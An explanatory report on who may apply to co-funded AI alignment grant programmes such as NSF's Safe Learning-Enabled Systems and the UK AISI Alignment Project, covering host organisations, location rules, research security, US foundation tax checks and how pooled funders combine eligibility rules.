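# Who can apply to co-funded AI alignment grant programmes, and from where

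## Co-funded alignment grants and their eligibility rules

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, act as their developers and users intend. A co-funded grant programme has two or more separate funders, such as a government agency and a foundation. Several have supported alignment and closely related safety research since 2023, with different rules on who can apply. The US National Science Foundation accepted proposals only from universities and non-profits in the United States, while the UK-led Alignment Project accepted them from organisations in any country, including companies.

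Alignment grants fund more varied work than the name suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the field as covering how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Among the project's first grantees, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, and a Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Not all funders use the word "alignment". The American call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), uses "safety", but it includes the alignment problem among its examples of unwanted behaviour, describing systems "competently achieving unintended objectives".

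### The main programmes

Four programmes have mixed money from different kinds of funder:

- The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. It set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and planned to spend $20 million.
- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, have paid for the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023. It holds more than $10 million in all, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the industry body that now manages it.
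- AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total passed £27 million, as the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
- Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA, a British public research funder, opened the multi-agent safety call in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts it at up to $10 million, for work on what happens when large numbers of AI agents with different owners interact.

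Most of these programmes have since closed, so at the end of 2026 their rules are mostly useful as precedents. The last deadlines for SLES and the multi-agent call have passed. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, but UK AISI, on its page *The Alignment Project*, now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Frontier Model Forum is keeping what remains of the AI Safety Fund for narrowly defined projects.

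The sums are also small compared with what single funders now spend. The four programmes total roughly $76 million, counting the Alignment Project's £27 million as about $36 million. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reported commitments of $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, $160 million to a new alignment organisation, Resolution, is about twice the total of all four programmes. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

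The eligibility rules of the smaller programmes still matter because much of the money from large funders is not open to applications. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of AI safety funders. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, and the Astralis Foundation does not accept unsolicited requests. A few private funders accept general applications, but researchers unknown to grantmakers depend heavily on open calls, which specify who may apply.

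### Why funders pool their money

Governments, foundations and AI companies have different motives for supporting alignment research. British ministers often talk about trust, which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" in the UK government's February announcement. Open Philanthropy became involved because of its concern about the risks of advanced AI. It recommended $5 million to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers through SLES.

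OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project and explained why in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI says AI companies are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. It also wants someone to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

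A joint fund lets each funder use the others' processes and resources, although OpenAI could have funded professors directly. OpenAI's money went into a selection process that AISI was already running, which had expert-reviewed proposals waiting for funds. Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits, which few foundations could supply themselves.

Pooling also reduces the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays for studies of the dangers of its own products, because somebody else's panel selects the proposals. The size of that reduction is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI states that its grant does not influence the selection, and *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), a call for proposals from the AI Safety Fund, promised that criticism of the funders would not rule a proposal out. NSF went beyond such assurances with a rule that barred employees of Open Philanthropy and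 Good Ventures from taking part in SLES proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

Funders who pool their money can keep their own conditions. The Alignment Project is an international call, but CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, contributed up to $1 million to it specifically for Canadian research.

### What an eligibility rule decides

Applicants to co-funded alignment grant programmes must meet the eligibility rules before anyone judges the quality of their proposals. These rules cover what kind of organisation may hold the grant, where it must be located, who may lead the project, and what work is in scope.

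Co-funded alignment grants normally go to organisations, even when one person has the idea and does all the work. The host organisation is the legal body that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and is accountable for it. In the Alignment Project, the funders contract with and pay only the host, as UK AISI explained in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The host pays any outside collaborators and bears the risk if one of them fails to deliver.

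Funders differ on which organisations can fill this role. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call welcomed "mission-driven" companies. Under the terms of the multi-agent safety call, set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a company may join a team but not lead one. A researcher with no host may need a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and administers a grant for a person or group that cannot hold one. The multi-agent call lets independent researchers submit proposals on their own, but the funders will not finalise an award until the researcher has found a sponsor or joined an eligible non-profit.

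Location rules are mostly simple, but they can apply to the organisation or to the work. NSF required a university to have both its accreditation and a campus in the United States. It also asked for a separate justification if any of the money would go to an eligible university's branch campus abroad.

The lead applicant, whom US agencies call the principal investigator, is the person responsible for the proposal. AISI required this person to be employed by the host on a contract that lasts as long as the funding. On a plain reading, a researcher with one year left on a contract could not lead a two-year project unless the contract was extended.

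Scope is the condition applicants are most likely to misjudge, because a programme's title may not reveal it. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes the alignment of individual AI agents, along with purely conceptual or policy work. A university team that wants to study whether a single model deceives its users is therefore ineligible, even if it meets every condition on organisation, place and leadership. Scope is also a matter of degree, unlike a condition such as charity registration, so it overlaps with merit. Reviewers for both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call assess a proposal's relevance alongside the quality of its science.

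Applicants can easily confuse the rules on location, nationality and employer, and may then give up too early or waste a month. NSF's location rule applied to the host institution, so a French citizen on the faculty at Princeton could lead a SLES proposal, but an American at the University of Toronto could not submit one from there. AISI, when asked, said that the Alignment Project has no nationality restriction, so a Nigerian and a Briton with the same job at the same university could apply on equal terms. The project did require lead applicants to be employed by their host. A supervisor could therefore lead a proposal, but her doctoral student could join only as a collaborator, because universities do not usually employ their doctoral students.

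### From being eligible to staying in the field

In the summer of 2025, a cognitive scientist at a Chilean university with an idea for an alignment project would have been eligible for the Alignment Project if she had a secure contract and her university qualified for grants from Chile's main research funder. AISI uses the second condition to decide whether an institution counts as academic.

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* (2025) gives an application window of 30 July to 10 September. In those six weeks, a university applicant had to prepare an expression of interest and a rough budget, and preferably talk to their research office, although UK AISI let applicants submit the form before they had every internal approval. Eligible applicants who learned of the call in September had ten days at most, and so little chance of applying in time.

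Next, AISI staff draw up a shortlist. They check eligibility, then mark each expression of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. A proposal must pass on all five. Newcomers are likely to struggle on capacity. AISI considered career changers case by case, but warned that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

If she is shortlisted, an AISI researcher helps her develop the idea into a full proposal over about three weeks. A panel that excludes that researcher assesses the proposal, and a selection board makes the decision. Individual funders in the coalition may add their own scoring. Her university must also pass checks on its legal registration and finances, so the project can fail for reasons unrelated to her or her science. UK AISI eliminated most first-round applications at the shortlisting stage. It received more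 than 800, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

A grant does not secure a researcher a career in alignment. If she moves to another university during the project, AISI ends the agreement, because it signed with the first university rather than with her. When the project finishes, she needs another grant or an employer who wants alignment research, and the programme that first funded her may no longer exist. SLES, for example, stopped after two deadlines. Someone who publishes two alignment papers and then returns to her old subject has done useful research, but the field has not gained a long-term researcher.

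Formal eligibility means being allowed to apply under the published rules, while actual reach means the people, countries and disciplines that apply and receive funding. A restrictive rule puts a definite limit on reach. In SLES, for example, no foreign university could be the host. An open rule allows wide reach but doesn't guarantee it. Organisations anywhere could apply to the Alignment Project, and applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 funded projects came from eight. That drop might reflect the strength of the proposals or where alignment researchers already work, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate the two. The totals also exclude everyone who could have applied but didn't.

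Some types of organisation may also be eligible but missing from the winners. NSF allowed independent non-profits to apply for SLES, but the first 11 projects it announced were all at universities, apart from one partner that was a university's own research institute. The list of winners doesn't show whether few non-profits applied or reviewers preferred the universities.

Terms outside the eligibility section can also limit who is able to use a grant. The Alignment Project would consider career changers, but it did not pay for training because it expected teams to already have the skills their project needed. A software engineer who wanted to spend six months learning the field before starting could apply, but would have needed other funding for those months.

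## Why funders' rules differ and how they combine

Most eligibility rules predate alignment grants and come from the law that governs the funder and the accounts it has to keep. A government agency answers to a legislature for where its money goes, while a private foundation answers mainly to the tax authorities. A company giving its own money has the most freedom, though it must also comply with sanctions law.

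### NSF's general rule

NSF sets out its general rules in the Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide. The current edition, 24-1, covers proposals submitted since 20 May 2024, and NSF has amended it with two supplements. An individual call can be stricter than the guide. SLES, for example, excluded companies altogether.

NSF's *Chapter I*, the part of the guide on who may apply, lists accredited universities with a US campus, American research and educational non-profits, and federally recognised tribes as eligible. American companies "may be" eligible. NSF may fund a company's unsolicited proposal if the project matters nationally, has special resources available, or is especially good. The American subsidiary of a foreign company must contact NSF before preparing a proposal.

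Foreign organisations are also in the "may be" group, but NSF "rarely provides direct funding support" to them. In a typical international project, NSF pays for the American part and somebody else pays for the rest. A US university that wants to pass part of its grant to a foreign partner must justify the benefit to American research and education. It has to explain at least:

- why the partner cannot get the money in its own country
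- why the partner can do the work more effectively than an American could
- what expertise, facilities, data or location the partner has that US researchers generally lack
- what significant opportunities for research, education or training the partner offers the United States

A proposal that involves a telescope in Chile would pass this test more easily than one that involves a theorist in Toronto. Canada has its own funding for alignment research, and the theorist has no unusual equipment or field site, so the case for including her would depend on her expertise.

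Unaffiliated individuals are not eligible, even if they are US citizens. NSF's reason is that anyone who receives federal money must be able to comply with 2 CFR 200, the government-wide regulation on grant administration, allowable costs and audits. NSF advises individuals to join an organisation that can comply.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NSF proposed to rename the guide the "Guidance on Financial Assistance" and revise its contents. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 American scientific societies, NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the first draft, and the deadline for comments on a second draft was 27 November. For now, edition 24-1 and its supplements remain in force.

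### What US foundations must check

American tax law lets a private foundation fund almost anyone, including a foreign university or a company, for a charitable purpose. But section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20% tax on grants made without the required checks, and those checks are much more demanding for some recipients than for others.

A foundation making a grant to an American public charity needs to do little more than confirm the charity's status. For most foreign organisations, the foundation must either obtain a determination, usually from a qualified tax adviser, that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity, or exercise "expenditure responsibility". This means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing an agreement that restricts the use of the money, collecting reports on the spending and reporting the grant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Grants to foreign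 government bodies, which can include state universities, are exempt from both procedures. A grant to a company always requires expenditure responsibility, wherever the company is.

Before a foundation can give an individual money for study, travel or similar purposes, the IRS must approve its selection procedure, which must be objective and non-discriminatory. The foundation can then reuse that procedure, so funding an independent researcher in Nairobi may be simple for a foundation that already has approval and impractical for one that doesn't.

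Philanthropic funders can be private foundations or other kinds of legal entity. In SLES, NSF's partners were Good Ventures, a foundation, and Open Philanthropy, which took part as a limited liability company. Applicants therefore can't tell much about which checks to expect just from knowing that a funder is philanthropic.

### How ARIA can fund work abroad

ARIA, the British public research funder, has more freedom than NSF to fund research abroad. The 2022 Act that created it requires it to consider the benefit to the UK, through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life, but does not require the research to take place there. In its calls, ARIA has generally expected more than half of a project's work to happen in the UK, with exceptions for foreign projects that would increase a programme's impact in Britain.

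ARIA funds foreign universities. Its *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects on verifying physical objects and living things, in a scheme that offers up to £500,000 initially. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology leads one of them. The projects are not about alignment, but this grant shows that a British public body can support a project led from an American university. NSF would rarely fund a project led from a British one.

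### Sanctions and research security

Sanctions apply to both public and private funders. An American foundation cannot pay an organisation whose assets the US Treasury has blocked, and a British one cannot pay anyone on the UK's sanctions list. Research security rules are conditions that governments attach to public research money, and they have multiplied quickly in the United States.

Many of NSF's rules implement the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. NSF (2025) bars anyone who is currently in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from a senior role on a project. These are, roughly, foreign state schemes that recruit scientists on terms such as secrecy or the unauthorised transfer of know-how. Senior staff must also have completed security training in the 12 months before they apply. Each year, universities must report any foreign source associated with a country of concern that gave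 them $50,000 or more. The countries of concern are China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, plus any that the Secretary of State adds.

NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), the first of the two supplements, did not change the rule on foreign organisations. It did bar American universities from receiving NSF money without a waiver if they have an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-funded centre for language and culture.

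In a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF announced that it would also ban NSF-funded work with organisations on US restricted-party lists. Under the ban, senior project staff could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from one during their award. NSF intends to introduce the ban in the 2027 fiscal year, together with its new guide.

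A broader change may come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is responsible for 2 CFR 200. In May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed revising it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The law firm Wiley writes in *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* that the proposal would ban "covered foreign collaborations", extending the Wolf Amendment, which is best known for limiting NASA's work with China.

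Van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, reported that NSF first wrote its new guide to match OMB's proposal but later abandoned that plan. The second draft, released for comment on 28 October, drops the matching language. OMB's changes may still reach NSF grants. FASEB points out that the draft guide's termination rules cite 2 CFR 200 without specifying a version, so OMB's final text on termination would apply to NSF awards automatically. According to Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, OMB cannot finalise its rule before mid-December 2026.

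### The case for keeping public grants at home

Many people think taxpayers should benefit from the research they pay for. This is a fairly strong reason to restrict funding to domestic researchers when a programme is meant to train people, but a weak one when it is meant to solve a technical problem. Researchers usually publish alignment research, so taxpayers often benefit from it wherever it is done. A method for detecting deception in AI models is as useful to Americans if it is invented in Toronto as in Princeton. Other benefits stay near where the money is spent, such as trained students, new companies and experts who can advise the government.

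Governments also want domestic capacity, so that they don't depend on foreign specialists to judge the systems their citizens use. But a funder can protect a domestic share without closing the whole programme to foreign applicants, as CIFAR did when it reserved its contribution to the Alignment Project for Canadian research. A country with few alignment researchers might build capacity faster by paying an established foreign group to work with its own people, but only if some of the expertise stays in the country when the grant ends.

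Auditing is a more practical concern. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped making awards that included a subaward to a foreign organisation. NIH said it had to account for "each dollar spent on foreign collaborations" and could not accurately track spending through its existing subawards. This is a good reason not to fund foreign organisations through an American intermediary, but a weaker reason not to fund them at all, since an agency can track a payment more easily when it pays the organisation directly. In September 2025 NIH announced a new application structure for international collaborations (NIH, 2025).

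The problem of recovering misspent money is harder to solve. A funder that has to sue in a foreign court may spend more on lawyers than it gets back, particularly on a small grant. Payment in arrears helps, because the funder pays only after the host organisation has done the work, but the host must then cover the costs in the meantime, which it may not be able to do.

Restricting applicants by location is a poor way to keep public money and sensitive knowledge from reaching a hostile state, although that risk is real for some AI work. Such a rule excludes a university in Toronto along with a military laboratory in Russia, and it does nothing about a professor in the United States with an undisclosed foreign contract. Lists of specific organisations and disclosure rules for individuals address the danger more directly. FASEB, which had lobbied against vaguer language, welcomed NSF's decision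 to tie its ban to named government lists.

Targeted rules still have drawbacks. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports warnings from research organisations that even NSF's softened proposal could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. A university unsure whether a foreign co-author is acceptable may tell its professor to find a different co-author.

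### The case for opening them

A badly behaved model released by a company in California may also harm people in Britain and Kenya, so their governments have a reason to want good alignment research wherever it happens. The usual objection is that every government then has an equally good reason to let others pay for it. Pooling money partly answers this objection, because each contributor pays a fraction of the cost and gets all of the published results.

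Expertise is also spread across countries. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, cites the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson to argue against OMB's proposal. Thousands of physicists from dozens of countries worked on the project, and the United States supplied a quarter of the workforce and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Miller, a University of Chicago physicist who took part, told OMB that such experiments would continue "without American leadership".

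The Higgs example is better evidence for allowing collaboration than for paying foreign applicants. NSF's current guide already permits a project in which each country pays for its own scientists, and alignment research has no equivalent of a particle collider that many countries must build together. The example does support the more modest point that the best person for a narrow topic may well be abroad, in which case a funder that can pay only at home has to fund its second choice or nobody.

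National programmes also miss capable researchers in countries with no alignment programme, who have no domestic funder however good their proposals are. This seems the best reason for openness. Defenders of national restriction can answer that philanthropists should fund these researchers, because philanthropists owe nothing to any particular electorate. That division of labour is sensible, but it fails if the philanthropists put their money into a fund that follows a government's rules.

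### Two ways to combine the rules

Funders that pool money can apply one set of eligibility rules to all of it, as in SLES. These may be the lead agency's rules, or they may admit only applicants whom every funder is able to pay. Funders can instead collect proposals through one call and each pay for those they are able and willing to support, as in the Alignment Project.

A common rulebook admits either the applicants that the lead agency may pay or only those that every funder may pay. Everyone admitted can compete for the entire sum, and everyone else gets nothing. Allocation admits any applicant that at least one funder may pay, but the applicant can compete only for the combined contributions of the funders that may pay them.

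Suppose funder A has £10 million for domestic universities and non-profits, funder B has £5 million for universities and non-profits anywhere, and funder C has £3 million for any organisation anywhere. The total is £18 million.

| Applicant | Money within reach under the intersection | Money within reach under allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic university or non-profit | £18m | £18m |
| Foreign university or non-profit | £0 | £8m |
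| Domestic company | £0 | £3m |
| Foreign company | £0 | £3m |

Under the intersection, B's and C's £8 million, which could have gone abroad, can go only to domestic applicants. B and C might accept this to use A's reviewers and contracts, especially if they have other funds for foreign applicants. Under allocation, both foreign and domestic universities can compete for the £8 million.

Applying the lead agency's rules gives the same result as the intersection if A leads. If B led, foreign universities could in principle compete for all £18 million, but A would have no power to pay them. The lead agency's rules therefore work only if every other funder may pay everyone eligible under them, or if the other funders can transfer their money to the lead agency to spend under its rules.

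Under allocation, the result also depends on who pays for what, so the funders should use the most restricted money first. Suppose every proposal costs £1 million and the 18 best come from 12 domestic universities, four foreign universities and two foreign companies. The funders can support all 18 if A pays for ten of the domestic projects, B pays for the other two and three from foreign universities, and C pays for the one from the fourth foreign university and the two from companies. If B and C first pay for eight domestic projects, A can fund the remaining four but none of the foreign ones, and it would have £6 million left for weaker domestic proposals.

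Even funders that coordinate perfectly cannot always fund the best proposals. If the top 18 included ten foreign ones, B and C could pay for only eight, and A would spend its last £2 million on lower-ranked domestic proposals. In this example, the funders can support all of the top 18 only if at most eight come from outside the domestic universities and non-profits, and at most three come from companies.

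Allocation is also harder for applicants to understand. A foreign company might see an £18 million programme and not realise that it is competing for £3 million against some of the world's strongest universities. According to the Alignment Project's guidance, companies could also face additional terms from the funding partners, and British public money for companies must comply with UK subsidy law.

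International coalitions may have no alternative to allocation. If an American agency can pay only American institutions and a Canadian agency can pay only Canadian ones, no applicant could meet a common set of rules that included both restrictions.

If two funders share the cost of a single project, it must satisfy both funders' rules, so allocation does not fully separate them. NSF's planned ban on restricted organisations would cover a project's senior staff as well as its money, so a foundation that paid half the cost could not exempt them. A researcher with a post at a listed university would have to give it up or look for a project that the foundation could fund alone.

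## The NSF programme for universities and non-profits in the United States

SLES applied NSF's eligibility rules to all the money its funders contributed. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could have funded a university in Toronto or a company in San Francisco directly, but the money they put into SLES could reach such organisations only through an American university or non-profit.

### Who could submit a proposal

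NSF published the SLES rules in February 2023. It accepted proposals from two kinds of organisation:

- Two-year and four-year institutions of higher education, including community colleges, that had both their accreditation and a campus in the United States. The institution applied on behalf of its faculty members.
- Non-profit organisations outside academia that were located in the United States and "directly associated with educational or research activities". NSF's examples were independent museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies, and it also allowed "similar organizations".

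To apply, a university had to be accredited in the United States and have a campus there. The American University of Beirut has American accreditation, but its campuses are in Lebanon and Cyprus, so it could not have applied.

SLES was open to non-profits as well as universities, which matters because a lot of research in the field happens outside universities. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in California, could have submitted its own proposal without involving a university. A campaign group that did no research or teaching would have had a much weaker claim to eligibility.

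Companies could not apply. This rule excluded public benefit corporations, which are companies with a social purpose written into their charters, even if they did the same safety work as an eligible non-profit. Foreign organisations and individuals could not apply either.

NSF did not require a non-profit to have existed for any minimum time, but a new one had more to do than a university whose research office applies for federal grants every month. It had to register with the government's systems before it could submit anything. NSF staff checked each organisation's finances before making an award, and NSF warned that proposals from new recipients might take longer to process.

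### Joining somebody else's proposal

Partners in an NSF project can submit linked proposals if each is eligible, or one organisation can apply and pass part of the money to the others through subawards. A company or foreign university could get SLES money only through a subaward or consultancy, with an eligible American organisation in charge.

The SLES rules did not prohibit such payments to companies or independent researchers. NSF asked every applicant to list the people involved, and its sample list included a paid consultant at a community college, a subawardee at another university and an unpaid collaborator at a corporation. To pay a foreign partner, applicants had to provide the special justification that NSF requires in all its programmes.

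An American university also had to justify using its own campus abroad, by explaining how the project would benefit from doing the work there and why the US campus could not do it. Carnegie Mellon, for example, has a campus in Kigali, Rwanda. Lower salaries in Kigali would probably not have justified spending SLES money there, because the same work could be done in Pittsburgh. A study of how self-driving software handles Kigali's traffic would have had a better chance. The requirement still applied if the university paid the branch campus through a subaward or a consultancy.

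These arrangements suited people who already knew an American professor. They were much less useful to a researcher abroad with her own idea, who had to persuade someone eligible to adopt it. That person could not then join any other proposal at the same deadline.

### Limits on individual researchers

At each deadline, a researcher could take part in only one proposal, whether as lead applicant, co-leader, senior team member or consultant. NSF did not list unpaid collaborators among these roles, so a company engineer could have helped several teams at once without pay, as long as none of them named her as a consultant.

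A limit like this spreads money across more people and stops a few famous researchers from appearing on every proposal. In a small field, it also restricts how many teams can include a specialist. If only twenty people in the country could check a certain kind of safety proof, at most twenty teams could include one of them, and each specialist had to choose a team without knowing which proposals the reviewers would like.

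NSF also limited each researcher to two awards as a leader, co-leader or senior team member over the life of the programme. This cap had no practical effect, because there were only two deadlines and each researcher could join only one proposal at each.

The enforcement clause was inconsistent with the limit of one proposal per deadline. NSF promised to make no exceptions, but it also said that it would accept "the first two proposals received" from anyone over the limit and return the rest without review. A cautious applicant would have assumed that the limit was one. The penalty could also hurt people who had followed the rules. If a consultant signed up for too many proposals, NSF could return a team's proposal without review even if its leader knew nothing about the others.

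Organisations had no such limit. A university with a large AI faculty could submit as many proposals as it had people to lead them.

NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals, even by writing letters of support. Both funders could see the proposals, so an employee with a stake in one would have had a conflict of interest. The ban did not cover people whose research the funders supported, so a professor whose laboratory already depended on Open Philanthropy grants could apply like anyone else.

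### How foundation money came under NSF's rules

Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million to NSF for regranting, so a winning university signed its agreement with NSF and followed NSF's conditions on spending and reporting. The university also had to acknowledge the philanthropic money in its publications. The grant carried a federal clause on buying American steel and construction materials.

NSF chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and made the award decisions. Its philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, had no vote, but they could watch the process and read the proposals, anonymized reviews, and summaries of panel discussions. They also received the researchers' annual and final reports. They could learn a lot about who was working on AI safety in American universities, which may have helped them with their own grants.

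NSF did not say how much of the programme's $20 million would come from its partners. If the $5 million was all the philanthropic money in that total, NSF supplied three dollars for every dollar from the foundations. That would be a good bargain for a foundation that wanted more safety research, but only if NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on something else.

Open Philanthropy had plenty of other money for applicants whom SLES excluded, but those applicants could not get its attention through the open call.

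Private co-funders sometimes keep some of their own rules when they work with NSF. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call with the Simons Foundation and several other partners, had the same list of eligible organisations as SLES. In its astronomy theme, however, NSF and Simons planned to pay half each, and applicants had to prepare half of the budget under the foundation's instructions, including its policy on overheads.

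### What NSF funded

NSF expected to make about nine SLES awards a year, up to five smaller ones and four larger ones. Five grants at the $800,000 ceiling and four at the $1.5 million ceiling would total $10 million, the budget for each year.

The first round was slightly larger. On 31 October 2023, five months after the first deadline, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Six were partnerships between institutions, including one among three universities. In all, 15 institutions took part. The University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each appeared twice. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported that members of a single robotics laboratory at Pennsylvania shared in one smaller and one larger project.

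NSF made further awards after the January 2024 deadline. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) confirms that NSF selected researchers in both rounds. If NSF kept to its $20 million plan, it had about $9.1 million for the second round.

Two later grants give a partial picture of that round. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a $400,000 award to aerospace engineer Kyriakos Vamvoudakis as the university's first SLES grant. Georgia Tech was not among the October 2023 winners, so the award must have come later. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, labels the work as collaborative, so the award was only part of a larger project.

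The other grant went to the University of Illinois. In *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, Adams (2024) reported $800,000 from what the university called NSF's "AI-Safety program". The program was probably SLES, because the sum equals the SLES ceiling for smaller projects and the news came eight months after the second SLES deadline.

### Did any non-profit outside academia win?

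No non-profit outside academia received a grant in the first round. The only recipient that was not a university was the Augusta University Research Institute, which shared a project with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Such an institute may legally be a separate non-profit, but it is still part of academia. Augusta University lists the project on its research portal as *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

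No independent non-profit is known to have won in the second round, but the Georgia Tech and Illinois grants account for only $1.2 million, or about 13% of the money that should have been available. A non-profit could easily be among the other winners.

The workshop that Alur and colleagues describe, held in Philadelphia in February 2025, provides a little more evidence. It brought SLES researchers together with other specialists in AI safety. The listed participants came from universities, NSF, NASA and two companies, IBM and the software research firm Galois, and none represented an independent non-profit. If several such organisations had won grants, at least one would probably have sent somebody, though a single winner might not have.

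The review criteria may have favoured universities even though the eligibility rules did not. NSF required every proposal to do well on both scientific quality and wider benefits to society, and its examples of those benefits included better science teaching and a larger scientific workforce. A university can point to the doctoral students it will train on the project. A non-profit laboratory without students could still make a good case by showing that its methods would make widely used AI systems safer.

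No community colleges were among the first-round winners either. This is less surprising, because their staff mostly teach and few have the time or equipment for a three-year research project.

### Whether anything has replaced SLES

SLES has no confirmed successor. NSF has archived the programme's page, which does not direct applicants to a replacement.

There have been calls for such a programme. Alur and colleagues argue that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from it, which makes it a good subject for government-funded academic research. Several AI companies now pay for outside alignment research, which weakens the claim about their priorities, but a company's interest can fade when its budget is tight. The argument supports non-profits as much as universities, because an independent laboratory that lives on grants has no more need than a professor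 to turn safety into a product.

The closest thing to a successor in 2026 is AI FORGE, an initiative of NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Granted AI, a grant search company, reports that the two agencies issued a request for information with a deadline of 22 June 2026. The topics include interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs), control and resistance to attack. These would cover a good deal of alignment research.

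In a request for information, agencies ask researchers and companies for their views but do not offer grants. The request leaves open who could apply if the agencies later launched a programme. A joint programme might well admit companies, which SLES excluded, because NSF's general guide would allow the agencies to consider them and DARPA regularly funds them. A foreign university is unlikely to be admitted while NSF's general rule remains in place.

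## Joint funds open to organisations in other countries

A university in Santiago could apply to the Alignment Project on the same form as one in London and, if it won, receive the money directly. SLES could have paid that university only through an American partner. Other joint funds have taken applications from abroad, but they differ in how they decide whether a foreign organisation is a genuine university or charity, and in what they offer companies.

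### Who could apply to the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project accepted three kinds of organisation from any country:

- An academic institution, meaning one that can receive money from the research funding agency of the country where it is based.
- A "relevant non-profit", meaning a legal entity that exists for a collective, public or social benefit and has registered as such in its own country. An American organisation with 501(c)(3) status, the main category of charity in US tax law, qualifies.
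- A "relevant for-profit", meaning an organisation that is primarily commercial.

Only the host organisation had to fit one of these definitions, so a consortium could include partners that did not. Companies that had spun out of universities could apply in their own right. A host could submit any number of distinct applications. A researcher could also submit several, but UK AISI wanted anyone who won more than one grant to show that they could run the projects at the same time. SLES allowed each researcher only one application per deadline.

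Every applicant then had to pass due diligence. AISI staff run the organisation through Spotlight, a UK government screening tool, confirm its legal registration and check that its finances are sound. Researchers abroad also face anti-money-laundering checks. Signs of financial instability or fraud end the application. An old university should have little trouble with the financial check, but a non-profit laboratory in its second year may find it harder if it has one large donor and a few months of reserves.

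A foreign applicant gave its own country's registration number instead of a British one. AISI encouraged it to add a DUNS number, an international business identifier, to speed up the checks.

### National rules inside an international fund

The Alignment Project is an international fund, but its definition of an academic institution depended on national rules. Its guidance gave three examples: eligibility for Research Council funding in the UK, for NSF or NIH funding in the United States, and for European Research Council funding in the EU. A university elsewhere had to find the equivalent agency in its own country and meet that agency's conditions.

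AISI presumably chose this test because it saves work. The national agency has already decided which institutions in its country do real research, so AISI doesn't have to investigate a Chilean university, for example, from scratch. But AISI also accepts the agency's other decisions, including those unrelated to research quality.

NSF's general guide accepts independent research non-profits, so an American museum with a research department would count as an academic institution in the British fund. Under the guide, American companies "may be" eligible too, so a start-up could argue that it is also an academic institution, although AISI would surely treat it as a company.

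NSF also bars any university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute, unless it has a waiver. On a literal reading, a barred university would not count as an academic institution for the British fund either. A private university could still apply as a registered non-profit, but a state university might not have that registration.

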